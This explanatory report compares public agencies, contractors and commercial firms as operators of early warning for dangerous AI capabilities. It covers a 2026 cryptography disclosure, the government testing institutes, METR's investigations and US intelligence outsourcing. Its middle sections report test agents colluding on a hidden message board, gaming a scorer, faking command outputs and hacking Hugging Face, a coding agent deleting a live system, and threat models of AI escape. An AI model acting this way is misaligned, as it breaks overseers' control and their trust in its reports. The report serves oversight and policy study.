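# Should government or private firms run early warning of dangerous AI capabilities?

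## What is early warning of dangerous AI capabilities?

Early warning of dangerous AI capabilities means noticing that an AI system has gained an ability that could cause large-scale harm, and telling people who can act while there is still time. The companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, often see such an ability first, because they test their models before releasing them. Health officials, ministers, allied governments and the engineers who maintain the internet's encryption may need to know almost as soon. A government could have its own officials warn them, hire a company to do it, or buy warnings from a firm that sells them to many customers.

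A capability is dangerous because of what someone could do with it, even if no one has done it yet. In hacking, the usual example is a model that can find serious software flaws unaided. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking functions at first. In biology, the worry is a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) identify biology, cyberattack, loss of control over AI systems and the concentration of power as the four most severe classes of AI threat.

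Automated AI research is a less obvious case, since a model that does the work of AI researchers may hurt nobody directly but could help build a successor that does. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should treat both kinds of model as catastrophically dangerous, largely because of when they can intervene. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors could find and monitor, but the finished model runs on only a few. The weights of the largest open models (the numbers that make up the model) come to about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and a state could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore judges that developing such a model is almost impossible to reverse. If he is right, the easiest time to act is before training, and a warning after that is less useful than a late warning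 about a software flaw, which the company can still patch.

### The four steps of a warning

Early warning has four steps. Someone collects evidence, someone analyses it and judges how serious it is, someone warns the people with the power to act, and those people respond. The operator is the body that runs this process day to day.

Good work at one step does not make up for failure at another. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as they did with COVID-19. They suggest working through imagined crises beforehand, such as an unreleased model copying itself onto rented computers. Participants would work out who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it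 would need to stop the model.

An early-warning operator provides information and leaves the decision to someone else, whereas a regulator sets rules and may block a release or fine a company that breaks them. A regulator needs good warning to know when to use its powers, but developers may volunteer less to an operator that can punish them for what they report. Several developers have adopted "if-then commitments", promises to take particular safety measures if a model crosses a stated threshold. These commitments rely on tests, so nobody has to forecast when a capability will arrive. But the thresholds differ substantially between developers, and Mengesha and colleagues see no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

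### Who holds the evidence

AI developers hold much of the best evidence, including test results for unreleased models and usage logs that record what customers ask released models to do. Outsiders see this material only if a developer grants them access or a law requires it.

Governments hold classified intelligence, such as intercepted messages, reports from human sources and material from allied services. This intelligence matters most for learning about foreign developers, who have little reason to volunteer information. Private firms hold commercial data. For example, a security company sees attacks on its customers' networks, and a cloud provider knows who is renting large amounts of computing power. The remaining information is public and appears in research papers, model releases, job advertisements and online forums. Analysts call work on this material open-source intelligence, or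 OSINT.

Developers decide how much of their evidence to publish. In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers published two attacks they had found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other works against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), and any reader could study the methods. Just over four months later the company withheld the methods behind a more serious finding.

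### Who could run it

Three types of operator could run early warning. A public agency employs officials who answer to ministers, legislatures and courts. A contractor is a private firm or person whom a government pays to do part of an agency's work. A commercial intelligence provider collects and analyses information on its own account and sells the results to many customers, which may include a government. Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about cyber threats, is an example.

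The three types overlap. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US eavesdropping and code-breaking agency. Some other bodies that take part fit none of the three types. Non-profit evaluators such as METR test and investigate AI systems. Whoever the operator is, the developers do much of the collecting and some of the analysis themselves.

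### Misses and false alarms

Any operator will sometimes miss a dangerous model and sometimes raise the alarm over a safe one. When dangerous models are rare, most alarms are false, even with a good monitor.

Suppose 5 in every 100 models are dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. On average, it flags 4.5 of the 5 dangerous models and 9.5 of the 95 safe models. That makes 14 alarms, of which about 68% are false. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, the same monitor would raise about 11 alarms, and 92% of them would be false.

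The operator can change the monitor's threshold, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. With a stricter threshold, the monitor might catch 60% of the dangerous models and flag 2% of the safe ones. It would raise about five alarms, three of them correct, and miss two dangerous models in every two hundred instead of one.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that a model is dangerous, *M* the harm from a miss and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Staying silent does *pM* of harm on average and raising an alarm does (1 − *p*)*F*, so the operator should raise an alarm when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. A model flagged by the monitor in the first example has a 32% chance of being dangerous, which is far above that threshold.

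However, an operator may consider the harm to itself rather than to society. Suppose a firm would lose a developer's business after a false alarm but bear little of the blame for a miss. If the two errors would hurt the firm about equally, its threshold is 50%, and it stays silent about the model with the 32% chance even if its analysts read the evidence correctly. Incentives can also lower the threshold. A firm that sells alerts may want a steady supply of them, and an agency that expects blame for every surprise has reason to warn about everything, until its readers stop paying attention. An agency whose ministers want to promote the AI industry faces pressure to raise the threshold. Developers face pressure in both directions. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and, according to Axios, had to persuade investors that business was sound while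 assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks.

### A real warning: the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

A case that became public in December 2026 went through all four steps. It concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank logins, messages and much else private. Many details of the case remain secret.

The developers collected the information themselves. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when they discovered flaws in some of the encryption methods the internet relies on, according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the US post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

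The government heard well before the public did. VandeHei dates the private conversations to the summer, when at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to unlock encryption. The Center, which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department, was known as CAISI until it became CAISSI in the autumn. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are keeping the exact dates of discovery secret, so outsiders cannot check. It is also unclear whether the summer talks covered these particular weaknesses or only the general pace of progress.

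The NSA responded before any public warning. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that it had asked the companies to pause their AI-powered cryptography research (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One source said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October; Google's work nearly stopped in November, and OpenAI paused too. VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether every company had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement. VandeHei also reported that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

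The public warning came on 2 December. In a press release, the NSA told the owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography and wrote of "a significant threat" (reproduced in part in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). In a joint statement with the White House cyber office and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA also said that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The two messages are compatible, since *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) explains that the urgent one was mainly for people who run classified and military networks, where information must stay secret for years. Eight companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the move to the new standards that day (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

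Many readers still could not tell how worried to be. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research on a theoretical attack against the post-quantum standards themselves, and it was easy to confuse the two. Independent cryptographers judged the theoretical attack impractical. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) called the rollout chaotic and said that even experts had struggled to judge how severe the threat was.

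Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cleared up part of the confusion on 3 December, when its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms now in use, and was unrelated to the research Anthropic had just published. He saw no immediate threat. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the British had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

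Some private firms knew more than the public. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods behind today's web encryption, were affected. Most specialists had to guess. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on widely used elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) collected these clues and complained that NIST, the US body responsible for the civilian standards, had named no algorithms. He believed the cryptographers who did know were bound to secrecy.

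In their statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

The pause is the most contested part of the response. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One source in Geo News estimated that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and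 give the agency a "first look" at significant findings. The NSA breaks codes, and under these rules it would be the first to be told which codes are weak. Soghoian asks whether it already knew of these weaknesses, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer.

### Four tests for an operator

The choice between a public agency, a contractor and a commercial provider can be judged on four counts.

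- **Accountability:** whether legislatures, courts or the public can find out what the operator did and make it answer for its mistakes.
- **Conflicts of interest:** whether the operator, or whoever pays it, stands to gain from exaggerating, delaying or burying a warning.
- **Leakage:** how readily protected information escapes from the operator to the public, rivals, investors or foreign states.
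- **Analytic quality:** how often the operator judges a danger correctly and in time, counting both its misses and its false alarms.

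## Who watches for dangerous capabilities today?

As of late 2026, no single body runs early warning from start to finish. The United States and Britain each have a government institute that tests frontier models, and the European Union has a regulator. Non-profits investigate particular companies or collect incidents from the public record. Private firms test models for the developers that hire them. Developers also monitor their own systems.

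### The government institutes

The US institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

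CAISSI sees unreleased models because developers have agreed to show them. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in spring 2026, and said it had renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The voluntary agreements let the government test models before and after release, but Transformer points out that no one in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to CAISSI's findings. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, offline. CAISSI had apparently run its own tests only days earlier, but Transformer concluded that the decision resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders, and that the tests had little influence on it.

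CAISSI's findings go to the Commerce Department. According to ABC News, two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of particular models, but CAISSI still publishes guidance. On 24 November, it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about how to measure the extra ability people gain from using AI.

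UK AISI is part of Britain's science department. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISSI's funding and more than three times its staff. Both comparisons imply a budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Like CAISSI, it has no regulatory powers and depends on developers for access to unreleased models. The developers' safety documents suggest that it uses that access well. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISSI. CAISSI may have reported vulnerabilities privately, so the lists are only a rough guide to how much each institute found.

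UK AISI also has more direct access to decision-makers. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The AI Security Institute (2026) sent a four-page letter straight to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and his office published it the next day.

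The AI Security Institute also publishes much of its research. One evaluation on its website compares the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which run only on computers the developer controls. Two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The gap is useful for early warning because it gives a rough idea of how long defenders have between the release of a closed model with a new hacking ability and the release of a similar open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw.

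The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack. Under the EU AI Act, it can demand information from companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU, and it can test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The European Commission, which the office is part of, can fine a company that refuses access. The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can send the office a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a risk across the Union. However, these powers centre on models on the EU market, so they may apply late, or not at all, to a model that a developer keeps for its own use.

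### Inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the non-profit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Later that year, METR carried out two investigations, each of a single company.

The first concerned an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a secret code. OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's opening statement, which beSpacific (2026) reprinted. OpenAI gave them about 1,300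 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the attack developed. On 8 July an agent set up a message board in a software cache on OpenAI's internal systems after deciding that it could not solve its exercise legitimately. More than 50 other agents posted there within a few hours. They soon worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could cheat on any exercise. But they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer or make the cheating look legitimate. Some ended their own runs to find out how the scorer worked and report back to the others.

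One agent found login credentials for Hugging Face and later designed a malicious upload that made the company's server share unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of agents were using this method. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, most often to learn more about the scorer. The investigators found more than 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked the output of a command. The fakes they saw were all crude tests, and the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive humans, but monitoring that relies on transcripts requires them to be trustworthy.

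OpenAI redacted almost nothing important from the report, but it had agreed a narrow scope with the investigators beforehand. They could study only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and almost all their data came from 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The scope excluded both, along with the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for fixing them.

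Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong pointed to other weaknesses. The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. With so little time, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, although one of those models had taken a small part in the incident. In one case the AI analysis did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. One reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI controlled its scope, could redact it and could refuse access next time. Another replied that OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and had twice invited the team back when the data proved inadequate. The extra visits improved the evidence, but they also depended on OpenAI's permission.

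METR's second investigation, at Anthropic, examined the less obvious danger of AI that speeds up AI research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic showed them data on its training methods and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts of a future model's performance, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

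In its main analysis, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 if models from other developers are included. These results are better evidence that progress has accelerated than that its pace has doubled. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

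METR had seen stronger evidence than it could publish. Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot choose between them.

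The investigation did show that Anthropic had been more confident in public than in private. In its public risk report of August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the unpublished version, which METR read, Anthropic put its best estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by then. Readers of the public version had no hint of this in August, and METR's review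 did not come out until November.

METR can publicly criticize a company even when it needs that company's cooperation. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and three months later Anthropic gave METR access for the longer assessment.

### Watching from outside

Other monitors work without access to any developer's systems. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, collects publicly shared conversations with AI systems and looks for cases in which a system deceived someone, schemed or otherwise behaved worryingly. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) report in *Signals in the Noise* that the Observatory has documented hundreds of incidents. They regard this kind of collection as one of the best methods available to outsiders, though a member of the Centre's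 staff was their expert adviser.

The method is cheap and requires nobody's permission. It can also catch problems that laboratory tests miss, because people use AI in settings that no tester has tried. Bollinger and colleagues give the example of a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. Given a routine bug to fix, it chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, causing a 13-hour outage. But the Observatory can find only incidents that users notice and choose to post, so a count in the hundreds does not show how common they are. The method is also better suited to detecting bad behaviour than dangerous capabilities, because a user who discovers that a model can help to make a weapon may have good reasons not to post the conversation.

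Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. They think the most reliable place to look is the traffic between AI agents and the few cloud companies that run frontier models, since an agent needs those companies' computers for every step of its reasoning. They say outsiders can monitor this traffic with existing methods, but they rate the feasibility as only medium. They rate the feasibility of detecting a system that copies itself to other computers as low unless a regulator can obtain the data. They accept that open-source intelligence cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most useful records belong to private companies. An agent that runs entirely on its owner's machine leaves even less for outsiders to see.

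### Firms and the developers themselves

AI companies pay Irregular, a startup formerly called Pattern Labs, to test their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired it to find out how people might use the models for cyberattacks or fraud and to recommend ways to prevent this, according to The Information in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*.

CrowdStrike is closer to a commercial intelligence provider, since it sells information about hackers to many customers. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought it in to check key findings and help identify security improvements, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A provider like this can tell its other customers about an attack it sees on their networks, but what it learns inside a developer is part of a confidential job for one client.

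Developers also publish warnings. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI report on customers they have caught misusing their models, for example to write malicious software or run scams. These reports draw on usage logs that no outsider holds, so they can reveal a new kind of misuse very early. But each developer chooses which cases to include and can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so neither the Observatory nor any customer could have seen it beforehand.

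### Access depends on consent

| Body | What it can see | Who pays | Whom it tells | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Models that developers agree to share; any open-weight model | US government, about $10 million a year | Commerce Department; informally, the White House | Guidance, but no model assessments since June 2026 |
| UK AISI | Models that developers agree to share; any open-weight model | UK government, about $80–90 million a year | Ministers, other agencies, developers | Research and comparisons of models |
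| EU AI Office | Information and models that it can demand by law, mainly for models on the EU market | European Union | European Commission | Findings, subject to rules that protect trade secrets |
| METR | What each developer agrees to show, including some unreleased models | Takes donations; no fee from developers for these two investigations, but free use of their models | The public and the developer | Its conclusions, after the developer's redactions |
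| Loss of Control Observatory | Conversations that users post publicly | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | The public | Its own findings, with no developer's approval |
| Irregular | Models that its clients give it to test | Developers | The client | Depends on its contracts |
| Developers | Their own models, tests and usage logs | Themselves | Whomever they choose, unless a law requires a report | Whatever they choose, within the law |

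Public and private work already overlap in most of these bodies. According to its website, METR belongs to a consortium that the US government set up, partners with UK AISI and gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. Britain is spending £100 million on a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits to use their models. This public laboratory will therefore get much of its resources from two of the companies whose models the government also needs to watch.

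CAISI and UK AISI test AI models for governments, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) slightly overstates the case when it says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by developers or by assessors that developers choose. Like private assessors, however, the two institutes can test an unreleased American model only if its developer agrees. A developer that dislikes a finding could offer less access the next time, whether the tester is a public agency or a private firm. No one needs a developer's consent to test an open-weight model, so both institutes can examine DeepSeek's published models more freely than the strongest unreleased American ones.

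Governments could also compel developers to provide access. The EU AI Act already allows this for many models. In the United States, Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report on Anthropic, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company. Congress already has the power to do that.

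## Did outsourcing weaken accountability in US intelligence?

US intelligence agencies have relied heavily on contractors since 2001. For years they could not reliably tell Congress how many contractors they used, what the work cost or why officials were not doing it. In that sense, outsourcing weakened accountability. There is less evidence on whether contractors are harder to punish than officials for the same mistake, and much depends on how well the agency writes and supervises the contract.

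### Why the agencies outsourced

US intelligence agencies shrank in the 1990s because the Cold War had ended and politicians in both parties wanted a smaller government that bought more of its services from companies. Some agencies lost as much as 40% of their capability, according to Ronald Sanders, a former personnel chief at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. Damien Van Puyvelde's doctoral thesis, *Challenging Accountability*, cites Sanders in the chapter *The evolution of public-private intelligence 'partnerships' during the Global War on Terrorism*.

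After the September 2001 attacks, the agencies needed people quickly. President Bush ordered the CIA to increase the number of analysts and the number of operations staff by 50% each, and the intelligence budget roughly doubled over the decade. But new officials take years to train, and the Defense Department's security clearance investigations took 150 to 410 days on average. Within a few weeks, a company could supply a former official who still held a clearance. Many people with the right experience had left government during earlier cuts, so the agencies were partly rehiring their own former staff through these companies.

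Budget rules also encouraged agencies to use contractors. Congress caps the number of employees at each intelligence agency, and it was more willing to provide money than to raise the caps. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA and then the CIA, explained that extra posts seemed permanent while a year's extra money did not. Much of the new money was emergency funding that Congress renewed annually, so agencies struggled to offer people careers. Managers who could not hire an employee could still pay a contractor. Sanders said he thought the resulting mix of work had come about "by default."

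The agencies then lost more of their own experts to their contractors. In a 2006 staffing plan, ODNI complained that contractors recruited employees whom the government had cleared and trained, then "leased" them back at a much higher price. At least 91 senior CIA managers left for the private sector in the ten years to 2011. An agency that loses experts this way has fewer people who can do the work or judge whether a contractor has done it well.

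Some critics believe officials outsourced to escape oversight. Van Puyvelde accepts that this may have happened in particular cases, but doubts that it explains the overall growth in outsourcing. Officials who want to avoid the usual checks can do so inside government, as Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld did before the Iraq War when he set up an office that bypassed the normal intelligence process. Hiring a company also means more people know the secret. Outsourcing may have weakened accountability even if nobody intended it to.

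### How many contractors, and at what cost?

The usual measure of outsourcing counts only "core" contractors, who work alongside officials on intelligence tasks, and excludes caterers, cleaners and the companies that build satellites. Core contractors made up 27% of the intelligence workforce in the 2007 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community and Its Use of Contractors* (2015), written after Edward Snowden, a contractor's employee, leaked NSA files. The agencies had about 100,000 government staff, which implies about 37,000 core contractors. Of these contractors, 27% supported collection and operations, and 19% supported analysis and production. Nearly three-quarters worked on the agencies' premises.

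Contractors' share of the workforce varied between agencies. Van Puyvelde reports that it was about 35% at the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2007. It was half at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, when James Clapper ran it from 2001 to 2006. The 70% figure often cited in this debate is the share of the intelligence budget spent on contracts of every kind, including those for satellites, so it is weak evidence of who does the analysis.

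In May 2008 the Senate intelligence committee put the average annual cost of a government civilian at $126,500 and that of a core contractor, including overheads, at $250,000. Specialists disagree about how to compare the two, partly because the government also takes on long-term pension and health costs for its employees. The agencies seldom gave saving money as their reason for using contractors. In 2007 they said they used 56% of core contractors for their unique expertise, about 10% because they were more cost-effective, and 5% to meet a surge in demand.

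Later official figures suggested the agencies were cutting back on contractors. ODNI told Congress that the number of core contractors at the civilian intelligence agencies fell by about 30% between the 2009 and 2011 fiscal years, but that figure proved unreliable. In 2014 ODNI's deputy head said the agencies were still rebalancing towards fewer contractors, but a year later the Congressional Research Service did not know the outcome.

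### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to check these numbers. GAO's *Civilian Intelligence Community* (2014) is the public version of a classified report from September 2013. It covers the CIA, ODNI, the FBI and five smaller intelligence offices in the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. Each reports its core contracts every year to ODNI, which compiles them into an inventory and uses it to brief Congress.

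GAO had planned to check the inventories for 2007 to 2011. Some agencies could not find their earlier submissions or said that retrieving them would take too long, so GAO concentrated on fiscal years 2010 and 2011. It drew a random sample of 287 records, covering 222 contracts or purchase orders, and compared each record with the contract documents. Because GAO had removed some sensitive contracts beforehand, the percentages describe only these records, not the agencies' contracts as a whole.

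GAO found that agencies had overstated or understated the money committed by more than 10% in about a fifth of the records. They could not produce complete documents for another 17%. GAO could confirm only about 43% of the spending entries at the worst-documented agency and about 77% at the best-documented one.

GAO also could not determine whether the number of workers was reliable in 37% of the records. Some agencies calculated it from the hours the company had billed, while others used an estimate made when they awarded the contract. For one contract, the first method gave 16 full-time workers and the second would have given 27. ODNI also changed its definition of a core contractor during the period covered by the reported 30% fall, and one agency stopped counting its computer help desk. ODNI compared the years anyway and did not explain to Congress how much the changes undermined the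 comparison.

GAO also checked the agencies' stated reasons for using contractors and found no evidence to support them in 40% of the sampled records. For 102 records, agencies cited "unique expertise", meaning that no government employee could supply the skill, but the documents for 81 of these contained no evidence of that. Some of ODNI's "unique expertise" contracts were for running workshops and preparing financial statements. The most common reason, given for 45% of the records, was "specified service", which describes what the agency bought but not why it needed a contractor. The 56% figure for 2007 came from an earlier inventory that GAO could not check, but these findings are a good reason to distrust it.

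The auditors could usually confirm the broad type of work, such as computing or programme management, but they could not work out how many people did each type or what it cost. Agencies could enter only one type of work per contract in the inventory, and in at least 128 cases the entry left out other services the contract covered. The inventory also did not identify contracts that came close to government decision-making, so Congress could not have used it to find out how many contractors were judging threats to the country.

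GAO examined records. It did not assess whether the contractors produced good intelligence or behaved badly, or compare their work with similar work by officials. Its findings therefore show that the agencies failed to oversee contractors properly, but not whether this made the intelligence worse.

Some of the problems have since been fixed. Of the ten entries in GAO's record of its recommendations, GAO closed five as implemented and five as not implemented. The inventory now lists up to three types of work per contract and flags contracts that are critical or close to government decision-making. ODNI's personnel office must check at least two agencies' submissions each year. But GAO had also wanted agencies to decide what mix of officials and contractors they needed for each function. The personnel office instead deleted the workforce-planning provisions from its directive in August 2015.

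### What only officials may do

Section 7.503 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's rulebook for buying goods and services, forbids agencies to contract out "inherently governmental functions". The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) set a single definition for all agencies, which covers any function so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it.

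The rule reserves for officials decisions that use the government's authority or make value judgments on its behalf, such as setting an agency's policy, hiring federal employees and awarding contracts. The regulation's list has also long included directing and controlling intelligence operations, but the definition normally excludes gathering information for officials and giving them advice, opinions or recommendations. A company may therefore collect intelligence and write an assessment of it, provided that an official decides what to do.

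The policy letter describes two further kinds of work that contractors may do under closer supervision:

- **Closely associated functions** come near to inherently governmental ones, and a contractor doing them could end up shaping an official's decision. Agencies must give special consideration to using their own employees, and must watch contractors closely if they use them. GAO puts some intelligence analysis in this category.
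- **Critical functions** are those an agency needs in order to carry out its mission and keep control of it. The agency must employ enough skilled people to understand what it needs, develop alternatives and manage the contractor's work.

Analysis of dangerous AI capabilities is formally advice, but it could easily determine what a government decides. A minister without technical training may have little choice except to follow an assessment that a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

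About 30,000 commenters on the draft letter sent a form letter asking the government to reserve all intelligence activities for its own employees. The final letter added combat and several purchasing decisions to the reserved list, but not intelligence work as a whole. About 240 people sent a different form letter, warning that the policy would discourage managers from using companies even where the rules allowed it.

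A recent rewrite of the regulation kept the basic ban. Schwabe's *Part 7* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows that agency heads must still ensure that no contract gives a contractor inherently governmental work. Contracting officers in the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, have had to use the revised text since 1 February 2026.

It is harder to tell inside an office which work is reserved for the government. ODNI admitted in 2006 that some contractors did work that was "borderline" inherently governmental. The White House budget office asked ODNI to investigate, but the Congressional Research Service could not establish what became of the study. Agencies can also use personal services contracts, but only with specific legal authority. Under these contracts, the government supervises a contractor's staff much like its own employees. In 2014 ODNI's deputy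 head acknowledged one case among core contractors and said that such arrangements were rare and short.

### Who can call a contractor to account?

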